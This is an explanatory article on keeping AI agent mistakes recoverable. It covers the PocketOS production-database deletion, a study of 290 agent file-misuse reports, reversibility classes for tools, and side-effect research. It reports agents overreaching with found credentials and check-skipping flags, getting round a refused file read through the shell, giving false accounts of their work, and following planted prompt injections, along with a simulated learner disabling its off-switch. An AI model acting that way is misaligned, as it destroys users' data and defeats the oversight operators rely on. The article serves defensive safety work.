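# Keeping AI agent mistakes recoverable: safeguards for irreversible and high-stakes actions

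## Why agent mistakes become permanent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to run an operation, such as editing a file or sending an email. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call, until the task ends or the user stops it. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work this way, and one session can run to hundreds of rounds, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Because the harness runs the calls, it can also refuse to run one.

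Agents now delete files, move money, write to customers and change live systems. Some of these actions are reversible, meaning that the agent or its operator already has the means to restore the earlier state exactly, but many are not. Safeguards for irreversible and high-stakes actions are the rules, tools and procedures that keep an error in such an action from causing lasting loss.

Suppose an online shop gives part of its customer service to an agent, which looks up orders, refunds duplicate charges, deletes duplicate accounts and emails customers. The agent handles 400 cases a day, its mean refund is $50, and it makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases. A customer asks whether the second charge on her card was an error, when in fact she placed two orders. If a chatbot without tools gets this wrong, it tells her something false, and any harm depends on whether she acts on it. If the shop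 agent gets it wrong, it refunds the $50. Its next tool call then starts from the changed state, and it may delete the account it took for a duplicate and email her to confirm. The shop can correct a wrong answer by sending a better one, but to reverse these calls it needs the customer's money back and a copy of the deleted account, and it cannot unsend the email.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

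Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four possible reasons an agent would do this. The post, which describes a feature in which a separate model allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a person, draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

The reason Anthropic focuses on most is overreach, which it calls being "overeager". The agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with a flag that skips the check. The shop agent would overreach if a customer asked only for a refund and it also deleted her second account to prevent another double charge.

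In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges an action's blast radius, the number of records, people or systems the action can affect. It confuses a shared resource with a test resource, or someone else's branch of the code with its own. The shop agent could easily mistake a father and son with the same name and address for one customer with two accounts.

In prompt injection, an outside attacker plants commands in a file, web page or other text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. The attacker can plant them in any field where the shop's customers can type.

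The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it had not seen this in practice, but that statement does not cover later models.

Anthropic concludes that the same defence, blocking the action, applies in all four cases. Blocking works whatever the cause, but someone or something must recognise the action as wrong before it runs. Overreach is hard to recognise because, as Anthropic says, it looks like reasonable problem-solving. Restoring the earlier state afterwards also works whatever the cause, and it doesn't require recognising the mistake in advance. But it is possible only if the earlier state can be recovered, and in the best-known case so far the operator believed for more than a day that it could not.

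### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 25, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about an incident that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates to the previous day. By his account, an agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

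To do this, the agent needed a credential, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it gave full access to Railway's API. The agent used it to send a single request with the delete command and a volume's ID. The API required no confirmation. The volume held the live production database that the rental companies depended on, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same request deleted them too. The newest copy Crane could access was three months old.

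Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on how the deletion happened. It adds that a volume deleted through Railway's web dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while one deleted through the programming interface was lost immediately, with no way to undo it. The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one project or environment did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In either case, the agent had far more power than its task required.

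Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging and had not checked. This reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked to account for an earlier action will produce a plausible story, and nothing shows that the story describes what led to the call. The sequence of actions is stronger evidence. The agent used a credential it happened to find and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, which is overreach almost exactly as Anthropic defines it. If it really did guess that the deletion would stay within staging, it also made an honest mistake about how much the deletion would affect.

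Early and later reports disagree about how much of the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, likewise treated three months of records as permanently gone. Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote when Railway still could not tell him whether any recovery was possible. On April 30, however, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway said the data was back. Leib quoted Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had it restored within 30 minutes of stepping in. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says "apparently in full".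 No outsider seems to have checked, but Crane, who has the most reason to complain, does not dispute that the data was recovered.

The deletion should still not be classed as reversible. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for events such as hardware failure, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The customer therefore could not see that recovery was possible and depended on Railway to carry it out. Another Railway user was less fortunate. In the forum post *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux describes how an agent setting up a new service connected it to the production database and overwrote the contents. The user's cheaper plan included no backups, and Railway replied automatically that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions like this".

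The restoration did not undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and, according to a reply in its forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, is separating backups from volumes.

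A much smaller mistake shows how much recovery depends on having a copy. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his syllabus and a set of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies away from the user's machine.

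### What 290 public reports show

The nearest thing to a survey of these mistakes is a study by Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues on GitHub, where developers report bugs; the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses and exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

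They class 158 of the reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, where someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses, where there was a flaw but no demonstrated effect. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits and leave out unknown values. Among those whose recoverability is known, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to recover from, and 31% were easy. In 42% the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets. In 68% of reports with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events, such as invented test results or recovery steps. By contrast, 83% of users noticed at once. Operators therefore can't count on an agent to report its own damage, although Baude's agent did.

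The researchers also coded the causes, this time across all 290 reports. The counts overlap, since one report can have several causes.

| Where the failure lay | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | The agent deleted files that the user wanted archived |
| Model | Unfollowed instructions | 56 | Instructions dropped out of a long session when the harness condensed it |
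| Model | Planted instructions | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak secrets |
| Harness | Guardrail failure | 147 | The harness refused a file read, and the agent read the file through a shell command |
| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | A user switched off delete protection for one clean-up, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | Users allowed every action in advance ("YOLO mode") |
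| User | Uninformative approval prompt | 31 | The prompt showed a short command that ran a script with unknown contents |

Some of the wrong actions are small slips. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads a bare tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead. A better understanding of the user's wishes would not have prevented this.

Harness failures appear in 218 reports and model failures in 168. Zhong and colleagues take this as a reason to move control out of the agent, and they built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The comparison is uncertain because whether a missing guardrail counts as a cause depends on which guardrails one thinks should have been there. The 83 weaknesses, which are flaws without harm, also probably inflate the harness count. Still, the larger share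 of harness failures is consistent with what happened at PocketOS, where the model made the wrong decision and the token, the interface and the location of the backups made it serious.

A larger problem is the sample. People write up disasters but rarely mistakes that one command fixed, so the 40% very likely overstates the share of all agent mistakes that are permanent. Harm that nobody noticed is also missing, except where security researchers found it. Their findings skew the figures on awareness in the opposite direction from the missing cases, and nearly a quarter of the 207 reports are demonstrations of attacks. The study also cannot rank products. It has 97 reports on Claude Code and 37 on Cursor, but nobody knows how many sessions produced them. The reports concern files, so they provide no evidence about refunds or emails.

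Public reports can also be wrong. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* repeated a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the only source was a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* describes the loss of a Swedish reality show's finished edit. The broadcaster blames human factors and a failed backup but has not ruled out AI.

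### Where a safeguard can act

Without a count of sessions there is no error rate, so the shop agent's 1% is an assumption. At 400 cases a day, it means four wrong decisions a day on average. If all four were wrong refunds that the shop never recovered, it would lose $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.99 to the power of 400, about 1.8%. A model with a tenth of the error rate would still make at least one wrong decision on about one day in three. Better models help, but the shop still has to plan for wrong decisions that go through.

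A safeguard against such a decision can prevent the action, delay it, or make it recoverable. A token that worked only for custom domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion without anyone having to judge the request. But the shop agent must be able to issue refunds to do its work, so preventing wrong ones requires a gate, a check that can stop a tool call before it runs. The gate would have to distinguish wrong refunds from right ones, and the two look much alike.

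Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, as Railway's 48-hour delay did for people who used the dashboard. But users notice a loss quickly because the data is gone, and a pending deletion leaves everything in place. A delayed deletion works better if the system hides the data immediately and destroys it later.

Recoverability requires the least foresight because it works on mistakes nobody predicted, whatever their cause. It needs a copy of the data that the agent cannot reach, and it cannot undo a leaked password or an email that a customer has already read. The shop can cheaply keep such a copy of its customer accounts, but for emails it can only try to prevent mistakes or delay sending.

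## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone and how much they can damage

Before the shop can decide which of its agent's actions to prevent, delay or leave to recovery, it has to know which ones it could recover from. It lists every action the agent can take and records whether anyone could undo it. Then it rates each action's blast radius and stakes separately.

The list should come from the agent's tools and credentials, because a description of its job will leave things out. The PocketOS token was intended only for changing web domains but also permitted deleting volumes, so a list of its intended uses would have left out deletion. If the shop's refund tool accepts any amount, the worst case is the largest sum the payment account will pay out, however small the average refund.

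Blast radius and stakes need separate ratings because an action can be high on one and low on the other. If the agent adds a wrong label to every customer record, it affects thousands of people without hurting them. If it emails one customer's new address to a violent former partner, it affects one person, who may be killed. Reversibility is separate from both. An email with the wrong delivery date can't be unsent, but it does little harm. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scheme for sorting agent actions by reversibility, to be used alongside severity ratings. They warn that a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

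### What exact restoration requires

Having an undo command is not enough. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions:

1. The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal, meaning the agent or person whose powers are in question, already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
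3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that keeps old values can meet the condition about records but fail the other two, as Railway's disaster backups did for PocketOS.

From these conditions Waghmare and Sufi build five classes, which they call Reversibility Classes.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Run it |
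| R1 | Restorable | The principal writes the recorded state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Run it, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
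| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works: the call disclosed information, destroyed something for good or had another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never without explicit authorisation |

R1, R2 and R4 match the terms reversible, compensable and irreversible. R3 covers cases like PocketOS, where recovery was possible but not under the customer's control. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. The class describes the effects of a call that succeeds as requested, so it covers wrong decisions by the agent but not tool malfunctions. The paper's accompanying software is a little looser than the suggested policy. It asks for approval from R2 upwards and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's existing rules.

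### Why the tool's name is not enough

The same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on the arguments the agent passes to it. A delete command with the ID of a staging volume would have done PocketOS little harm. The scheme therefore classifies each tool by its broadest effect, then lowers the class for particular kinds of call, such as a file edit that runs only as a preview.

A lowering rule has to recognise a form known to be safe, not just check that dangerous words are absent. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes, so a rule that put every SELECT query in R0 would let some changes through. Reviewers miss such exceptions too. When an AI model suggested ratings for the registry described below, it put a tool that searches a web page in R0, overlooking an option that saves the output to a file.

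The scheme assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise. This is cautious, but a class that is too high only produces an unnecessary question, while one that is too low may let a deletion run. An operator can lower the class by recording a reason, or by having the harness save the earlier state and confirm the copy before each call. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. No override can lower the class of a disclosure.

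The class can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. Looking up an order changes nothing, but it puts the customer's name, address and purchases in the model's context, and any tool that sends data out could then disclose them. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises the class to R4 for any call that can send data out, unless all its destinations are on an allowlist. The shop agent starts each case with a lookup, so this rule would apply to all its emails. The shop could allowlist the email address on the order, but a dishonest customer could still trick the agent into emailing her someone else's details.

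### The hints that tools declare

Classifying hundreds of tools by hand is slow, but many tools already carry labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting a harness to tools on other programs, called servers. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A post on the project's blog explains these hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

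| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a harness might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | Its changes can destroy, and do not only add | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties | True | Distrust what it returns |

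A missing hint defaults to the worst case, as in the class for unknown tools. Model Context Protocol reports that many servers ship without hints and that harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A server can also declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. The project's reference documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. For the shop, that means basing decisions only on hints from servers it runs itself and treating other hints as information.

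Even an accurate hint omits most of what recovery depends on: whether the action can be reversed, who may reverse it, what compensating for it would take, and how long recovery remains possible. For example, Railway's delayed and immediate deletions have the same destructive hint.

A hint on one tool also can't describe the risk of combining tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. A prompt injection in that content can make the agent send the private data out. The shop agent has all three abilities, since it reads customer records, reads whatever customers write and sends email. The danger would remain even if every tool carried accurate hints. Proposed additions to the Model Context Protocol's labels would help a harness notice such combinations, but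 none was final in March 2026.

### How far the classes can be trusted

To test the classes on real tools, Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the strictest class. R4 therefore holds more than half of the 203 tools that have any effect. These classifications are draft judgements, and nobody has measured how often the tools cause permanent harm in use.

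To measure how much the hints miss compared with the registry, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes by a fixed rule. Read-only tools go to R0, other open-world tools to R4, and the remaining tools to R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint describes compensation. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the rule put 118 (24.5%) in a different class from the registry, 85 of them higher and 33 lower.

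If a harness requires approval for actions rated R2 or higher, 61 of these differences change whether it asks. For 41 tools, the hints would trigger a prompt where the registry ratings would not, and the registry lists 22 of those tools as having no effect at all. The other 20 tools would run without a prompt under the hints, although their registry ratings require one. Ten of these 20 have a read-only hint while the registry lists them as R4, which is the worst possible disagreement.

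In these cases either the hints or the registry could be wrong, so the registry's accuracy matters. Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools, sampled from every class, and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this was not an independent check, because the rater was a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

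Most mismatches were in the middle of the scale. For tools that the registry puts in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 for R1 to R3. Only one of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable kept its class. The overall match of 51% probably understates the match across the whole registry, where R0 dominates, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's description seldom makes clear. Incidental notifications are also disputed. If changing a calendar entry also emails the guests, the scheme rates only the change to the entry, while a stricter reviewer would count the email as a disclosure.

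People agree much more when they only have to say what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people independently label 120 MCP tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. They labelled the type of action (such as read, send, spend or delete), the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

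These figures are not directly comparable to the 75 of 148, because the tools, the statistics and the independence of the raters all differ. Still, the contrast makes sense, since the annotators could see "delete" in a description and did not have to say whether a backup existed. The shop can probably rely on such labels for what its tools do, but it has to supply the facts about recovery itself.

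Automating even the easier labelling introduces errors. Yan also had a language model label tools from the same descriptions, without looking at the arguments of individual calls. When a simulated rule banned a category of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that needed a prompt from 4% to 7%. When the model labelled ten tools chosen for their difficulty ten times each, the type of action it assigned to five of them changed between runs.

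### Replaying recorded attacks

A classification is useful only if it improves decisions about which calls to stop. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted the points where each policy would have paused the agent for approval but did not rerun the agent with those pauses.

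Planted instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible action in 29 of them. The session-aware version of the classes would have stopped to ask at all 29. A simpler policy of asking before every call that writes would have caught 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating web requests as a way to send data out rather than as ordinary reads, since an agent can put stolen text into the address it requests.

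The classes did not reduce the number of approval prompts. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, they would have produced 1,904, against 1,895 for the simpler policy. The increase was larger in AgentDojo's tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, the only area where the classes caught more attacks. Prompts on harmless runs there rose from 34 to 47. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, which are closest to the shop's work, both policies would have asked for approval 776 times in 456 runs. At that rate, the shop's 400 cases a day would produce about 680 approval prompts.

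The evidence thus supports a narrow improvement. Treating web requests as possible leaks catches attacks that a rule about writes misses, but this doesn't require five classes. The replay doesn't test whether the finer distinctions between R1, R2 and R3 prevent any harm.

### Computing the undo, or counting the tools

Instead of assigning a class, a system can try to construct the undo itself. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this by having a person write down, for every tool that changes something, how its effect could be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of tool calls that would lead back to the earlier state, and scores each step from 0 to 1:

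- If another tool is an exact inverse, the step scores *w*, the author's confidence in the note.
- If the tool's effect is reversible only while some condition holds, the step scores *w* while it holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool compensates but leaves a loss, such as a fee, the step scores *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the tool uses up something irreplaceable or affects an outside party, the step scores 0.

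The sequence's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. If the author has a confidence of 0.95 in a compensating step, the step scores 0.855 and passes with a loss of 0.1, but scores 0.76 and fails with a loss of 0.2. In the airline tasks, cancelling a flight has no exact inverse because rebooking it creates a new reservation number, which is one reason to separate inverses from compensation.

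The attraction is that a reviewer can inspect the proposed undo and object to a particular step. However, when Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six agent models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, it improved the mean task-completion score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while the largest loss, 0.24, came in retail. There POLAR often refused to let agents process returns and exchanges because these affect outside parties, even though the customer may want the return. It would also refuse every email the shop agent tried to send.

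It is also unclear whether the search for an undo helped. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the gain was 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system. The gate may have helped weak agents simply by blocking their actions. Kang and colleagues also never ran the proposed inverses, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

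Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, are interested in a different problem, what happens when a user changes her mind while the agent is working. They use four classes, which they call idempotent (the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible, and summarise a task in one number:

reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

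For the shop agent, only the order lookup counts, so the ratio is 1/4. If the shop keeps a copy of each account from which the agent can restore it, the ratio rises to 2/4. But adding nine lookup tools to the original four would raise the ratio from 1/4 to 10/13 (0.77) without making any refund or email safer. The formula gives equal weight to a tool that can email every customer and one that changes a font. Zhai and colleagues infer from the ratio how many costly actions to expect in a run, but that follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. The ratio can describe a set of tools, but it doesn't measure risk. The experiments by Zhai and colleagues use simulated tools and concern recovery from changed requests.

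They also put a sent email among the compensable actions, since the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in R4. A correction can make up for a wrong delivery date but not for a leaked home address. An email tool that accepts free text could send either kind of mistake, so R4 is the safer class for it.

### The shop agent's four actions

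The table takes the agent as the principal and assumes that the shop has not yet added any safeguard.

| Action | Class | Blast radius of one call | Stakes | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | R0 | One customer's record | Low, until the agent sends the data on | An option that exports the result |
| Refund a charge | R3 | One customer, up to the tool's largest refund | About $50 on average | R2 if the customer has agreed that the shop may charge her again |
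| Delete a duplicate account | R4 | One account, or more if the tool accepts a list | Order history and any store credit | R3 with a copy that staff can restore |
| Email a customer | R4 | One recipient, or more if the tool accepts a list | From a wrong date to a leaked address | Nothing, since a disclosure keeps its class |

The suggested policy would require a person to approve three of the four actions, including every $50 refund. A separate rating for stakes is useful here because the shop can afford to lose a wrong refund, even though the refund's class reflects that the money may never be recovered. A limit on the amount would protect the shop better than having a person approve each refund.

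The refund is easy to misclassify because refunds are usually the remedy for a wrong charge. In that case, the wrong charge is the action classified as R2. Waghmare and Sufi caution that even then, the existence of a refund command does not show that the consequences are bounded. If the charge overdrew the customer's account, the refund will not cover her bank's fee. When the refund is itself the mistake, the shop has a record of the payment but no authority to take the money back from the outsider who received it.

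How far a mistake with a public post can be undone also depends on whether the agent wrongly published or wrongly deleted it. If the agent announces a sale that does not exist, deleting the post restores the page, but people have read the announcement and some may have placed orders. Publishing is therefore R4 even though a delete command exists. If the agent instead deletes a genuine announcement, the shop can post a saved copy of the text, but the replies and any links to the original are probably lost, so the deletion is compensable at best.

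The three conditions don't protect changes that someone else makes to a file after the agent's edit. Suppose the agent makes an error in the shop's internal price list, with a copy saved beforehand, and an hour later a colleague corrects other prices in the same file. All three conditions hold, since the earlier state is on record, the agent may write it back, and no outsider has seen anything. Yet restoring the copy would erase the colleague's corrections, as whole-file restoration did in every such case that Waghmare and Sufi tested. They treat protecting later work as a separate requirement. The R1 label was accurate when the agent made the edit but became misleading once the colleague changed the file. The shop should therefore check that the file is still as the agent left it before restoring the copy.

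## What research on side effects says about measuring reversibility

The R0 to R4 classes depend on people's judgement of each tool. An older line of research in reinforcement learning instead tries to calculate reversibility from a model of the possible situations and the moves between them. In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more.

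*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. Rewarding one thing implicitly treats everything else as worthless, so the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need penalties for damaging walls, electrical sockets and everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want. They therefore suggest a general penalty on changing the environment, which would spare the designer from listing every possible accident.

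### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the learner's reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

One approach to limiting side effects penalizes an agent according to how far the current state has moved from a baseline state, with a weight, β, that sets how heavily this deviation counts. It uses a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

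To measure deviation, they first define how reachable state y is from state x:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any way of acting can achieve

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes long routes count for less. R is 1 if x and y are the same state, γ if one certain step connects them, and 0 if no route exists. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states s:

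deviation = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a customer's account can be active, suspended or deleted. The shop agent can suspend an active account, reactivate a suspended one and delete an active one, but a deleted account can't be restored. The account is active now and would stay active if the agent did nothing, so "active" is the baseline. With γ = 0.9, suspending and deleting the account compare as follows.

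| State s | R from active | R from suspended | Loss from suspending | R from deleted | Loss from deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suspended | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.063 | | 0.633 |

The penalty for deleting the account is ten times the penalty for suspending it. If γ is 1, so that only permanent losses count, the penalty is zero for suspending and 2/3 for deleting.

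A simpler measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, looks only at how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Its defect is that every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, whether the learner breaks one vase or a hundred. The researchers tested both measures in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner gives the shortest route but leaves the box stuck for good. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Neither push allows an exact return to the start, because the learner ends up on the other side of the box, so unreachability penalizes both equally. The learner pushed the box into the corner with unreachability and took the longer route with relative reachability.

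Relative reachability is still a weak measure of blast radius. If a state describes all of the shop's accounts at once and γ is 1, the penalty is 2/3 for deleting one account, 8/9 for two and 26/27 for three. The hundredth deletion adds almost nothing. Adding up a separate penalty for each account would avoid this.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what happens to other goals instead of other states. The designer gives the learner a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the learner could still expect from that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

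penalty = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the learner does nothing, and an action cuts the second to 4. The penalty is 6, or 0.3 when divided by the total of 20. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, this lowers the action's reward by about 0.2.

The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designer cares about. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that requires it, so protecting many arbitrary goals will often protect the right one too. In the gridworld tests, just five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. But almost every goal in a world of a few squares depends on the same movements, and goals that involve a shop's records may overlap much less.

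The penalty also applies when an action makes other goals easier to achieve. In one test, a learner would soon be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch. The version penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because doing so improved its prospects for nearly every goal. The version penalised for both gains and losses left the switch alone and was shut down. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same difference in their tests, though they note that penalising gains can also discourage the learner from making improvements people want.

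### What to compare with

Both measures depend heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | The comparison state | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation when the learner began | Preventing changes that others make |
| Inaction | The present as it would be if the learner had never acted | Undoing its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The present as it would be if the learner had skipped only its latest action | Missing delayed harm, unless the learner also looks ahead |

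Krakovna and colleagues call the first error interference. They tested for it with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt, moving towards a hungry customer. The learner could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so with the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the learner to take the dish off the belt. An agent that restores an old snapshot over a colleague's later work makes the same kind of mistake.

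The second error, offsetting, appeared when the learner earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the learner had not acted, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step under the inaction baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the learner collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The shop agent would make the same kind of error if it refunded a duplicate charge, closed the case and then charged the customer again.

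Stepwise inaction avoids both errors because it penalises each action only once. However, an action such as putting a vase on the belt does no damage until later. To catch this delayed damage, the learner has to simulate doing nothing from the state after the action and from the state without it, then compare the two futures. The simplest version of attainable utility preservation does not run this simulation, and it disabled the off-switch.

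Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver stops steering. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car would incur no penalty. The shop agent could face a similar problem halfway through merging two accounts, when stopping would leave some orders attached to neither. The baseline in that case should be a known safe procedure, such as finishing the merge or handing the case to staff.

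### Learning to reset

These penalties require a model of what each action does. Other methods learn from experience which actions cannot be undone. They address safe exploration, the problem of letting a learner try unfamiliar actions without causing damage it cannot repair.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies, or rules for choosing actions. A forward policy does the task and a reset policy returns everything to the starting state. They work together as follows:

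1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failure 0, this is the probability of success.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the learner drops the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. If a set number of reset attempts fail in a row, a person resets the environment by hand.

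In a gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a target with half the manual resets of ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated animal running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as in ordinary training and earned more reward.

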